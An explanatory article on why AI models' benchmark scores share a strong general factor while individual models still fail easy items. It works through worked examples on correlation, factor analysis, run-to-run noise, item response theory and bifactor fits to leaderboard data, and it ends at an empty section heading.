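# The general factor in AI benchmark scores and the uneven skills beneath it

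## Two facts about AI test scores that seem to conflict

The general factor in AI benchmark scores is a statistical pattern in which AI models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so a single number per model captures much of the difference between them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers and outside testers use to compare models such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Benchmarks cover different skills, including mathematics, software repair and reading images, and nothing about the tasks themselves guarantees that a model's scores on them will be so closely related.

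The research group Epoch AI measured how closely 15 benchmarks agree on the ranking of models, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median for a pair of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs from the same field, such as two coding tests, and only slightly lower, at 0.68, for pairs from different fields. Some of this agreement is to be expected because the models range so widely in ability. Results on one of the benchmarks run from GPT-2 XL, from 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order.

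The other fact is that models which solve very hard problems still fail at easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models on 544 elementary prompts. One prompt shows a picture and asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96 to 98% right on a single try. But the prompts come in families of four close variants, and when a model had to answer all four variants correctly in all four runs, those five models' scores fell to between 80.5 and 92.4%. The researchers kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five test models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so the prompts are not a fair sample of easy questions. The result shows that the best models still fail at some easy questions, but not how often they do so in ordinary use.

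This unevenness is usually called the "jagged frontier". The term comes from an experiment with 758 consultants, which *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recounts. Help from a model greatly improved the consultants' work on tasks within the model's abilities, but made their work worse on one task that was about as hard but outside those abilities. Such failures can occur even if skill at one thing goes with skill at everything else, as a small table can show.

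### The score matrix

A score matrix is a table with models as rows, benchmarks as columns and scores in the cells. Here is an invented one, with four models, three benchmarks and scores in per cent:

| Model | Maths | Coding | Charts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| D | 90 | 80 | 70 |

The four models average 20, 40, 60 and 80, so they rank clearly from weak to strong. But B beats C at coding although C is stronger overall, and C beats D at reading charts. B also scores twice as high at coding as at maths.

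Real matrices are larger, and many of their cells are empty because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, assembled one with 39 models and 14 benchmarks in which only 42% of the cells hold a score. A column can also be a single question, called an item, with a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Humanity's Last Exam* page shows such a matrix for a benchmark of very hard academic questions. It has 19 models and 1,792 items, and 39% of its cells are filled.

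### Correlation and the positive manifold

Correlation measures whether two columns rise and fall together. For each model, take the distance of its score from the column's average, x on one benchmark and y on the other. Then

r = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

where Σ means the sum over all models. Every column in the invented table averages 50. For maths the distances are −20, −20, 0 and 40, and for coding −40, 10, 0 and 30. The products add up to 1,800, the squares to 2,400 and 2,600, and r comes to 0.72. Maths and charts also correlate at 0.72, and coding and charts at 0.62.

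Epoch AI's figures are rank correlations, which apply the same formula to the models' ranks instead of their scores. Epoch AI uses ranks because scores bunch up as a benchmark nears its ceiling, so the relation between two benchmarks is rarely a straight line. In a small table, this choice can change the correlation a good deal. The rank correlation between coding and charts is only 0.40, because the two benchmarks put B, C and D in different orders and ranks ignore how far A's scores fall below the others.

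A table has a positive manifold when every pair of tests in it correlates positively. The invented table has one, but Krakauer would not accept it as evidence because his definition requires at least five models with scores on both benchmarks in each pair.

The correlation between two benchmarks doesn't depend on how hard either one is. If you subtract 10 points from every model's coding score, all three correlations stay the same. So if all the leading models were equally bad at counting mugs, you couldn't tell from the correlations between benchmarks. This explains a good part of the apparent conflict, because the correlations depend on how models compare with one another, while people who complain about jaggedness often compare one model's results with what a person would expect of it.

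### Boiling the table down to one number

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the single weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out the most. Analysts usually standardise the scores first, subtracting each column's average and dividing by its standard deviation, so that each benchmark has a variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of 1. Three benchmarks then have a total variance of 3. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise larger weights could increase the spread without limit.

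The best weights for the invented table are 0.60 for maths and 0.57 each for coding and charts. The weighted sum, called the first principal component, has a variance of 2.37. The total variance is 3, so the component explains 79% of it.

That percentage depends partly on the number of benchmarks. If the three benchmarks had been unrelated, any one component would still have accounted for a third of the variance, and with ten unrelated benchmarks it would have accounted for a tenth. Published figures for AI models, which range from about half to 90%, are therefore not directly comparable if one comes from a handful of benchmarks and another from dozens.

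When every correlation in a table of test scores is positive, a theorem about matrices guarantees that the first component's weights all have the same sign, whatever the tests measure. The shared sign therefore adds no information beyond the positive correlations. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a first component whose main weights are all positive, between 0.19 and 0.30, and interprets it as general capability. The informative results are how much variance the component explains and how even its weights are.

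The second component is the weighted sum that captures as much of the remaining variance as possible. In the invented table, it gives coding a positive weight, charts an equal negative weight and maths a weight of zero. It explains 13% of the total variance and separates B, which is better at coding, from C, which is better at reading charts.

Using the first component alone, we would predict a score of about 60 for C on charts and about 40 for B on coding. Their actual scores are 80 and 60. The difference between an actual score and the one predicted from general capability is called a residual, and both of these residuals are about 20 points. A component can explain 79% of the variance in a table and still miss an individual score by about 20 points, because "variance explained" describes the table as a whole, and most of the variance in this one comes from the large gap between A and D.

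The idea of a general factor goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman. In *General Intelligence* (1904), he found that children's results in different school subjects correlated positively with each other and with their ability to tell musical pitches apart. He took all of these as estimates of "one great common Intellective Function". According to Krakauer, the first component has typically accounted for 40 to 60% of the variance in human test batteries since then.

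### Shared variance and total variance

PCA makes no distinction between what a benchmark has in common with the others and what belongs to it alone. Factor analysis does. With one factor, its model of a standardised score is

z = a·g + u

where g is the model's position on the general factor, a is the benchmark's loading and u is everything peculiar to that benchmark, including measurement error. A loading is the correlation between a test and the factor; *Factor Analysis*, a guide for researchers who build questionnaires, treats anything above 0.30 as at least moderate.

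If the benchmarks share only g, the correlation between any two of them must equal the product of their loadings. With three benchmarks, the loadings are then easy to calculate by hand. The square of the maths loading is the product of the two correlations that involve maths, divided by the one that does not, which is 0.72 × 0.72 / 0.62, or about 0.84. The maths loading is therefore about 0.91.

| Benchmark | Weight in first component | Correlation with first component | Loading on general factor |
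|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Coding | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Charts | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

Squaring a benchmark's loading gives the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. This is 84% for maths and 62% for each of the others, an average of 69%. The first component explained 79%, ten points more, because PCA analyses total variance and so includes variance that coding and charts do not share with any other test. *Dimensionality Reduction in Surrogate Modeling*, a review of these methods, traces the difference to the diagonal of the correlation matrix, which holds each test's correlation with itself. PCA keeps the 1s there, while factor analysis replaces them with estimates of the variance each test shares with the others.

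Writers use "loading" loosely. Krakauer, for example, applies it to the weights in the first component (the 0.60 and 0.57 above), which are smaller than the correlations. Separately, three benchmarks can't show that one factor is enough, because estimating the three loadings uses up all three correlations and leaves none to check the model against. A test of the one-factor idea needs at least four benchmarks, and preferably many more.

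### Three things people mean by "uneven"

People use the word "uneven", or "jagged", for three different observations, and each calls for different data.

*One model across tasks.* Model C gets 80 on charts and 50 on maths. In the invented table, this gap is a real feature of C, because the two benchmarks have the same average. In practice, if every model does badly on a benchmark, a low score there reflects the benchmark's difficulty. Subtracting the benchmark's average, or better, the score that the model's general capability predicts, leaves the part that is particular to the model. Whether the raw or the adjusted score matters depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to let a model count stock in a warehouse cares about the raw score, even if rival models do just as badly.

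Models A and B both score 30 on maths. If the benchmark has 100 questions, they may have solved the same 30 or two completely different sets of 30, and the score matrix would look the same. Model D solves 90 questions, and the 10 it misses could all be among the 30 that A gets right. The totals don't rule this out, so a general factor across benchmarks is compatible with a strong model failing items that a much weaker one passes. Measuring how often this happens requires a matrix with items as columns, like the one from Stanford AIMS Lab.

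The same model can answer a prompt correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, because language models usually pick each next word partly at random. The strict score of Kelly and colleagues mixes this randomness with unevenness across tasks: a model fails a family if it reliably gets one of the four variants wrong, but also if it makes a single mistake in sixteen answers. The researchers therefore also report a lenient score, which requires only one success in four tries, and the five best models reach 100% on it. For those five, at least, most failures on the strict score look like inconsistency rather than a complete lack of the skill.

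Randomness between runs also affects the general factor, because noise pulls correlations towards zero. In 1904 Spearman proposed correcting for this by dividing the correlation between two tests by the square root of the product of the two tests' correlations with their own repeats. To check the formula, he had a man and a woman shoot at a target of numbered bands, both aiming at the same series of numbers. The man's rounds correlated with each other at 0.74, the woman's at only 0.36, and his with hers at 0.52. The corrected figure is 0.52 / √(0.74 × 0.36), which is 1.00 to within rounding, as expected when both people aim at the same numbers. The correction can overshoot, and on his school data it gave 1.01 and 1.04, although no true correlation can exceed 1. Still, two benchmarks with noisy scores may have more in common than their raw correlation suggests.

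## Telling a stable skill gap from run-to-run noise

A cell in an item-level score matrix often comes from a single attempt. If a strong model scores 0 on an item and a weaker model scores 1, one attempt each isn't enough to tell whether the strong model lacks a skill that the weaker one has or made a mistake on a question it usually gets right.

A stable skill gap is a difference in an item's success probability, p, which is the share of attempts that would succeed if the model tried the item many times under the same conditions.

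### Why repeated attempts differ

Scores vary from run to run mainly because models choose words partly at random, to a degree controlled by a setting called temperature. At temperature 0 the model should always take the most probable next token (a word or piece of a word), but in practice the results still vary. Lee (2026), in *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, ran 14 models twice on 294 questions at temperature 0, and 5.37% of the 4,116 results changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Computers round numbers differently depending on the order in which they add them, and that order can vary with the hardware and with how many other requests a server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can decide which one the model picks.

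For agents, which work through a task in many steps with tools such as a search command, one changed word can alter everything that follows. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which the model Qwen3-32B attempted the same change to the Django web framework. The runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and put its code in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

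Scoring can vary too. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) had three language models grade the same answers repeatedly. Even the most consistent grader gave an answer the same score only 72% of the time, although its scores averaged over runs had a reliability of 0.992. Results also depend on the test harness, the software that runs the benchmark. Lee's harness counts an answer as wrong if it reaches the length limit.

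Rerunning a benchmark doesn't reveal errors in its answer key. If the key for a task is wrong, a model that solves the task correctly every time is marked wrong every time, which looks just like a stable weakness. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, a customer-service simulation, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

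### How much of the variance is chance

For one item, the variance of a 0-or-1 result is p(1 − p). It is zero if the model always passes or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 when p is 0.5. Over a whole benchmark,

total variance = variance of p between items + average of p(1 − p) within items

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an early guide to the statistics of AI evaluation, uses this split. In one example, the items' success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance between items is then 1/12 and the variance from chance within items is 1/6, so chance makes up two thirds of the total. Averaging K attempts per item divides the chance variance by K and leaves the variance between items unchanged. Two attempts cut the total variance by a third, and four cut it by half.

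Chance can also account for the smaller part of the variation in scores. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on each of 87 long professional tasks. The variance was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, so chance made up 22% of the total. The within-task variance was concentrated in a minority of tasks, and the median task's score hardly changed between runs. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) compared 50 responses per item from Qwen3-8B on six benchmarks. On all six, responses differed more between items than between batches of responses to the same item. So a model's strengths and weaknesses across items are partly real, at least under fixed test conditions.

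Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. If a model always gives its more probable answer to a true/false question, a 51% chance of being correct becomes 100%, and a 49% chance becomes 0%. In Miller's example, where these chances are spread evenly from 0 to 1, this triples the variance between items, from 1/12 to 1/4. The model's profile then looks more jagged, and every rerun may show the same gaps, even though many of them come from tiny differences in probability.

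### Two equal models that disagree on 84 items

If two models, A and B, each have a 0.7 chance of passing every item on a 200-item benchmark, there is no skill gap between them on any item. When each model is run once, the chance that exactly one of them passes a given item is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, so they will disagree on about 84 items. On average, A will pass 42 items that B fails, and B will pass 42 that A fails. A reader could mistake either set of items for evidence of a special strength.

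The totals are uncertain as well. The standard error of each, which is the typical distance between a single run's score and the model's true average, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or 3.2 percentage points. The difference between the two totals has a standard error of 4.6 points, so one model would lead by 5 points or more about three times in ten by chance.

Running each model again shows how often its own results change. Here A's two runs also differ on about 84 items, so noise is enough to explain the difference between A and B. In general, if A succeeds on an item with probability p and B with probability q, their results differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same model differ with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), averaged over A and B. Subtracting this average from the probability that A and B differ leaves (p − q)², the square of the real gap between their success probabilities.

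Now suppose A has a 0.9 chance on each of the first 100 items and 0.5 on the rest, and B has the reverse. Both still average 70%. Their results differ on about 100 items, while two runs of the same model differ on about 68. The excess of 32 is the number of items times the squared gap in chance of success, 200 × 0.4². The number of differences between A and B, 100 here against 84 for the identical models, barely distinguishes a pair with a large gap on every item from a pair with none.

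Finding out which items have a gap takes more runs. One strict rule is to count an item only if one model passes it in every run and the other fails it in every run. For the two identical models, the expected number of false alarms falls quickly:

| Runs per model | Items with a clean sweep, though no gap exists |
|---|---|
| 1 | 84 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 0.2 |

The rule also misses most real gaps. With five runs each, it would find only about 4 of the 200 between the two specialists. Showing that two models have different profiles takes far fewer runs than identifying the items responsible.

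Wang (2025) made this kind of comparison for more than a hundred thousand pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. When two models have similar scores, chance usually contributes more than stable gaps do to the differences between their item results. On MATH500, a set of maths problems, the standard error due to stable differences was typically less than half of that due to chance. Variance is the square of standard error, so stable differences typically made up less than a fifth of the total variance. Most single-run disagreements between similar models on that benchmark are therefore probably due to chance. The relative size of the two parts depends on the temperature. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, chance contributed more than stable differences at temperature 0.8 but less at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same. This is much what one would expect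 from Miller's argument about rounding.

### Paired tests and clustered questions

When two models take the same test, a paired comparison subtracts one model's score from the other's on each item and works out the standard error from those differences. Items that are hard for both models then cancel out. (It gains nothing in the 200-item example, where no item is harder than another.)

On HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 programming problems, Wang finds that two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Pairing, which compares the models problem by problem, lowers this to 8 points. Averaging over many attempts at each problem as well lowers it to between 2 and 4.

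A paired test of total scores can't detect unevenness. It would find no difference between the two specialists above, because both score 70%. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses two paired tests on individual tasks over repeated runs. McNemar's test counts the tasks that enter or leave the set an agent solves every time, and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares the number of successes on each task. But both also test for a net shift, so they can miss gains on some tasks that cancel losses on others.

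Many benchmarks also contain groups of related questions. MGSM has 2,500 items, but they are 250 maths problems in ten languages each, and a model that misunderstands a problem in one language may well misunderstand it in the others. Clustered standard errors account for how strongly scores within a group are correlated. Miller found that clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM. For the same reason, a weakness that seems to cover a dozen questions may be caused by one confusing passage.

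### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If a model has success probability p on an item and makes k independent tries, it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k and every time with probability p^k. Researchers call the benchmark averages of these two probabilities pass@k and pass^k. If p = 0.7 on every item and k = 5, pass@k is 99.8% and pass^k is 16.8%, so the same model can look nearly perfect or quite poor depending on the metric.

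Bjarnason and colleagues measured run-to-run noise on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. They combined three models, two scaffolds (programs that connect a model to its tools) and two temperature settings to make 12 agents, and ran each agent on the full set ten times, for 60,000 attempts in all. The best and worst scores of the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. They calculate that, at the median level of noise, it takes 9 runs per agent to reliably detect a true improvement of 2 points and 36 runs to detect 1 point.

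The agent DeepSWE-preview, run with the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average try, 52.9% at least once in five tries and 15.5% all five times. If it had the same 34.4% chance of success on each task, it would be expected to solve 88% at least once and 0.5% all five times. So it is much better at some tasks than at others. Still, on 37% of the tasks, five tries would be expected to include both successes and failures.

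Newer agents are also inconsistent. Sediqin and colleagues ran five of them five times each on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work that sorts results into pass, partial and fail. The share of tasks that changed category from run to run ranged from 18% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Of the full 87 tasks, Sonnet passed 24 at least once and only 12 every time. On Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line tasks, Claude Fable 5.1 passed 43 of 66 tasks in its first run, but failed 21 of those 43 at least once in five runs. Five runs give only a rough measure of instability. In a separate set of runs on all 87 Agents' Last Exam tasks, 25% changed category for Sonnet, compared with 46% on the 50 tasks.

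Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times per task on τ-bench and on GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. They score consistency as the average of (2p − 1)², which equals 1 − 4p(1 − p) and so falls as the chance term above rises. Consistency was low for all the models, and small models often matched or beat large ones. The researchers suggest that large models vary more because they have more ways of attempting a task. The measure may also raise small models' scores, since a model that fails every task every time gets a perfect 1.

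### Which claims of unevenness survive repetition

A correct answer in one run is weak evidence that a model can reliably answer the question. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) presented the same questions to models in eight ways. On hard questions from SuperGPQA, an academic test, five language models later missed 14 to 36% of the questions they had answered correctly at first. Wrong answers are also unstable. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated tasks that an agent had passed, its average score fell, and when they repeated tasks it had failed, the average rose. A list of surprising failures from a single run will therefore usually shrink on a second run, because some of those failures were partly due to bad luck.

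Lee's results held up better. In the first run, the best model overall missed 31 questions that at least one of the other 13 models answered correctly. When Lee counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right in both runs, 29 such questions remained. Some of the 29 may not be stable gaps, because the best model fails a question under this rule even if it missed it only once. Better evidence is that the questions follow a pattern by task type. Using one fixed model for each type, such as coding or maths, answers 21 of the 29 correctly, though Lee chose those models using the same questions.

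Model updates provide the most detailed test. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two pairs of small models on 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam, asking each question ten times. The total score rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. By Cacioli's count, the Llama update reliably improved results on 11.0% of the questions and worsened them on 10.3%, while the Qwen update improved results on 15.3% and worsened them on 12.7%.

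Cacioli's threshold for counting a change, two correct answers in ten, was too low for items of middling difficulty. An item with a constant success probability of 0.5 would meet it about half the time. But most of the counted changes were much larger. About 15% of all items for Llama and 24% for Qwen shifted by at least four answers in ten, which an unchanged item would do at most about one time in nine. Much of the movement must therefore be real, and the totals rose only slightly because large gains and losses on individual questions largely cancelled out.

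For the Llama pair, Cacioli also tried a single run at temperature 0, which flagged 329 items as changed. A quarter of these (83) showed no reliable change over ten runs. The single run also missed 179 of the 425 items that Cacioli classed as reliably changed, though the generous threshold inflates that number. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) uses one such answer per version to count the items that models stop answering correctly after an update, and treats the counts as free of random variation because the answers are reproducible. If Cacioli's figures carry over, a substantial minority of those losses are noise.

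A gap that persists across many runs may still be caused by the test format. *Measured or Real?* (2026) put 2,365 easy science questions to 15 models in 32 formats, which varied the wording, the order of the options and the number of worked examples. The study measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well a single format shows which questions are hard for a model. The results ranged from 0.04 to 0.65, so for some models, results in one format barely predict which questions will be hard in another.

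## How uneven items add up to a strong general factor

A trait that accounts for only a tenth of the variation in models' results on one question can account for nearly all of the variation in their totals over 200 questions. This is the main statistical reason a strong general factor can exist alongside so many surprising failures.

### The item response model

Item response theory comes from the design of human exams. It describes each test-taker by an ability, θ, and each item by a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The chance of a correct answer is

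P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. Discrimination sets how steeply P rises with ability. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that two problems solved by the same fraction of models can differ in how informative they are, and discrimination captures this difference.

Suppose that models' abilities follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that a benchmark has 200 items, each with difficulty 0 and discrimination 0.7. A strong model, one standard deviation above average, has a 67% chance of passing each item and will get about 134 right. A weak model, one standard deviation below average, has a 33% chance and will get about 66 right. The weak model will still pass about 22 items that the strong one fails, since the chance of this is 11% on each item. But it has practically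 no chance of getting the higher total, because the expected gap of 67 items is about seven times the standard deviation of the difference between the two totals.

The 22 reversals need not be luck. "Chance" in this formula covers everything that ability and difficulty leave open, which includes run-to-run noise but also stable quirks, such as a topic missing from a model's training data. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement, gives the quirks a term of their own. With every discrimination set to 1, the log-odds of success, ln(P / (1 − P)), become

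θ − b + γ

where γ has a separate value for each pair of model and item. A model that has memorised one particular question has a high γ on it. Separating γ from run-to-run noise requires repeated attempts at the same item.

### From one item to a long test

In the 200-item example, results on any two items correlate at only 0.10 across models. To see what this implies for the total, apply the one-factor model to standardised items, with the same loading, √r, for each:

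item score = √r · t + e

where t is the trait, with a variance of 1, and e is everything specific to the item. The trait explains a share r of the item's variance, which leaves 1 − r for e. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, r is also the correlation between any two items. A correlation of 0.1 between items therefore means that the trait explains 10% of each item's variance, and not 1%, as a reader used to squaring correlations might expect.

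Now add up n items. The trait parts all rise and fall together, so they sum to n√r · t, with a variance of n²r. The specific parts partly cancel out, and their variances simply add up to n(1 − r). The trait's share of the variance in the total is

n²r / (n²r + n(1 − r)) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, which Charles Spearman and William Brown published independently in 1910. The share is the test's reliability, and it also equals the correlation between two separate tests of n such items. With r = 0.1:

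| Items | Variance from the trait | Variance from item-specific parts | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 250 | 45 | 0.85 |
| 200 | 4,000 | 180 | 0.96 |

Two 200-question benchmarks that share no questions would correlate at 0.96, even though a question from one correlates at only 0.1 with a question from the other.

The formula assumes every item is equally related to the trait. Real items differ, which changes the exact figures but not the way the trait's share grows. The result also depends on which models take the test. If their abilities varied half as much, the trait's variance in the 200-item total would fall to a quarter, from 4,000 to 1,000. The specific parts would still contribute 180, so reliability would drop to 0.85.

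For the same reason, a benchmark can rank the whole field well but still rank the top models poorly. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the reliability at a given ability level as 1 − 1/(I·σ²), where σ² is the variance of ability among the models and I is the sum of P(1 − P) over the items. P is the model's chance of answering an item correctly. With 200 items and a variance of 1, reliability is 0.98 for a model with a 50% chance on every item, but only about 0.5 for one with a 99% chance.

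### When the specific parts are related

The most important assumption is that the item-specific parts are independent of one another. If they are related, they do not cancel out as the test gets longer.

*DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, has questions that are far from independent. It has about 45 questions for each of its underlying rules, and a model that gets one question on a rule right tends to get the others right too. The correlation within rules averages 0.90 across 30 models. A group of 45 questions therefore gives only as much information as 45 / (1 + 44 × 0.90), or about 1.1, independent questions, and the whole benchmark gives as much as about 130. Part of this clustering arises because some rules are hard for every model, and item difficulties could account for that part. Even so, a comparison that treats each rule as one observation can't separate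 Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1.

Other benchmarks come much closer to independence. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) fitted item response models to five older benchmarks and measured the correlations that remained between items. These correlations averaged between 0.002 and 0.011 per benchmark, and at most about 2% of pairs exceeded 0.20. But small correlations also add up in a long test. An average leftover correlation of 0.01 among the specific parts of 200 items would add about 360 to the variance in the table above, twice what the independent parts contribute. The trait's share of the total would fall from 96% to 88%.

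Items in the same benchmark often share a topic, a format and a scoring method. Suppose a general factor explains 7% of the variance of each item, a factor shared by all items in its benchmark explains 3%, and the other 90% is specific to the item. Items then correlate at 0.10 within a benchmark and at 0.07 across benchmarks. In the total score on a 200-item benchmark, 67% of the variance comes from the general factor, 29% from the benchmark factor and 4% from individual items.

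This benchmark still has a reliability of 0.96, so high reliability doesn't show that a test measures general capability. Two such benchmarks correlate at 0.67, close to the median of 0.68 that Epoch AI found for benchmarks from different fields. Adding questions could never raise this correlation above 0.70, because the part specific to each benchmark grows along with the general part. In the average of six benchmarks, however, the general factor accounts for 92% of the variance, because the benchmark-specific parts cancel out as the item-specific parts did.

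Statisticians call this arrangement a bifactor model. In item response form, the log-odds of success on an item are

a₀g + a₁s − b

where g is general ability, s is an ability specific to the item's benchmark, and the item has a separate discrimination for each. The standard version assumes that g and all the specific abilities are uncorrelated with one another.

### Six structures tested on 4,287 models

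In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested whether real results have this structure. They used 4,287 models submitted by March 2025 to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The data contain about 88 million answers to six benchmarks: MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge), GPQA (graduate-level science), BBH (a mix of hard reasoning tasks), MATH Level 5, MuSR (multi-step reasoning about loosely structured problems) and IFEval (following instructions).

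The full set of more than 20,000 items was too large to fit at once, so the researchers drew small random samples of items from every benchmark, fitted six structures to each sample, and repeated this 400 times. The table gives two of their measures. The comparative fit index (CFI) shows how well a structure reproduces the correlations between items, and 1 is a perfect fit. The AUC is the chance that a structure scores a correct answer higher than an incorrect one, among answers held out of the fitting, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

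| Structure | Abilities behind a result | CFI | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| General only | g alone | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | One per benchmark, each partly a product of g | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Correlated | One per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | g, plus an unrelated one per benchmark | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Correlated bifactor | g, plus one per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.89 | 0.77 |

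A model with six independent abilities predicts held-back answers as well as any other structure, but can't explain why the benchmarks correlate. A model with one general factor explains much of that correlation but predicts individual answers slightly less well. The bifactor model does well on both measures and fitted significantly better than every simpler structure in all the samples. The correlated bifactor model reproduces the correlations more closely still, but its much worse predictions suggest overfitting. Hardy and colleagues therefore prefer the plain bifactor model.

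Its fit is still imperfect. None of the six reaches a CFI of 0.95, the conventional minimum for a good fit, though the researchers argue that such cutoffs come from much smaller studies. They also caution that bifactor models of human data tend to exaggerate the general factor and to absorb dependence between items that has other causes. Nobody has yet established whether the same happens with AI models.

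A further check was to shuffle the items, so that each "benchmark" became a random mixture of questions, and fit the structures again. The bifactor model's CFI fell by only 0.05, to about 0.80, compared with 0.76 for a single general factor. The bifactor model therefore kept nearly half of its advantage even though the benchmark labels were now meaningless. Some of this remaining advantage must come from the model's flexibility, and some may come from groups of related items that span several benchmarks.

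The specific abilities are also hard to measure once g is removed. In held-out data, the median reliability was 0.85 for g, 0.68 for the ability specific to IFEval and 0.62 for the one specific to MATH, but below 0.30 for the other four benchmarks. These figures come from small samples of items, and longer tests would raise them. On this evidence, though, a model's IFEval result contains a good deal of usable information beyond its general level, and its BBH result much less.

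### What the general factor leaves over

Even under the best-fitting structures, Hardy and colleagues found pairs of items whose results were related after accounting for all the fitted abilities. Answer format may be one source of this, because if some models often fail to give answers in the form the scoring software requires, they will lose marks on a group of otherwise unrelated items. All six structures generally underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related.

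The clearest exception was the relation between IFEval and MuSR, which was weaker than the structures predicted. Training may explain this. Compared with otherwise similar models, those that use a chat template, the fixed layout that marks who is speaking in a conversation, had much higher IFEval-specific ability and much lower MuSR-specific ability. The data are observational, so the template itself may not be the cause.

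The models are not independent of one another either. Many leaderboard entries are modified copies or blends of a few base models, so 4,287 submissions provide less evidence than 4,287 separately trained models would. To see how much this matters, the researchers divided up the variance in benchmark scores. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks accounted for 43%. The contributor, meaning mainly the account that submitted the model, accounted for 8.6%, or about 15% of the variance that remains after removing benchmark difficulty. The model's architecture accounted for 4.2%, and how it was tuned and deployed accounted for 1.9%.

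The 9% of variance linked to contributors may reflect real differences in ability, not just noise or favouritism, because contributors differ in their data, computing budgets and training recipes. The share was 7.8% when the analysis included model size, and 3.0% in the estimated abilities after controls for size and type of tuning. Contributors accounted for more of the variance than architecture however finely the researchers grouped the models, but the 95% intervals overlap widely, at 3 to 13% for contributors and 2 to 10% for architecture.

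Model size is much more closely tied to g than to most of the specific abilities. For every tenfold increase in parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), g rose by 1.05 units and the ability specific to MMLU-Pro by 0.52. The other five specific abilities changed by between −0.08 and 0.13. Hardy and colleagues measure the stability of such a slope as

β² / (β² + τ²)

where β is the average slope and τ² the variance of the slope from one context to another. The result is 0.97 for g and 0.53 for raw benchmark scores. At 0.53, the slope varies about as much as its own average size.

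The researchers warn that the figures of 0.97 and 0.53 are not directly interchangeable, although the contrast between them looks like strong evidence for g. The raw-score figure includes variation in the slope across benchmarks, contributors, architectures and types of tuning. Differences between benchmarks alone make up 30% of that variation, and a single factor shared by all the benchmarks can't vary in this way. The figure for g comes from abilities estimated after controls, and its τ² is the variation between random samples of items. It shows that the link between size and g hardly depends on which questions the researchers drew.

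Even with a strong general factor, which models rank highest depends on whether they are ranked by leaderboard score or by g. The two rankings correlate at 0.86, and about 90% of the models in the leaderboard's top tenth are also in the top tenth by g. But of the roughly 43 models in the leaderboard's top 1%, only one is in the top 1% by g. The estimates of g take account of each model's size, tuning and contributor as well as its answers, so some of the differences in rank reflect those adjustments.

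### Fitting abilities without benchmark labels

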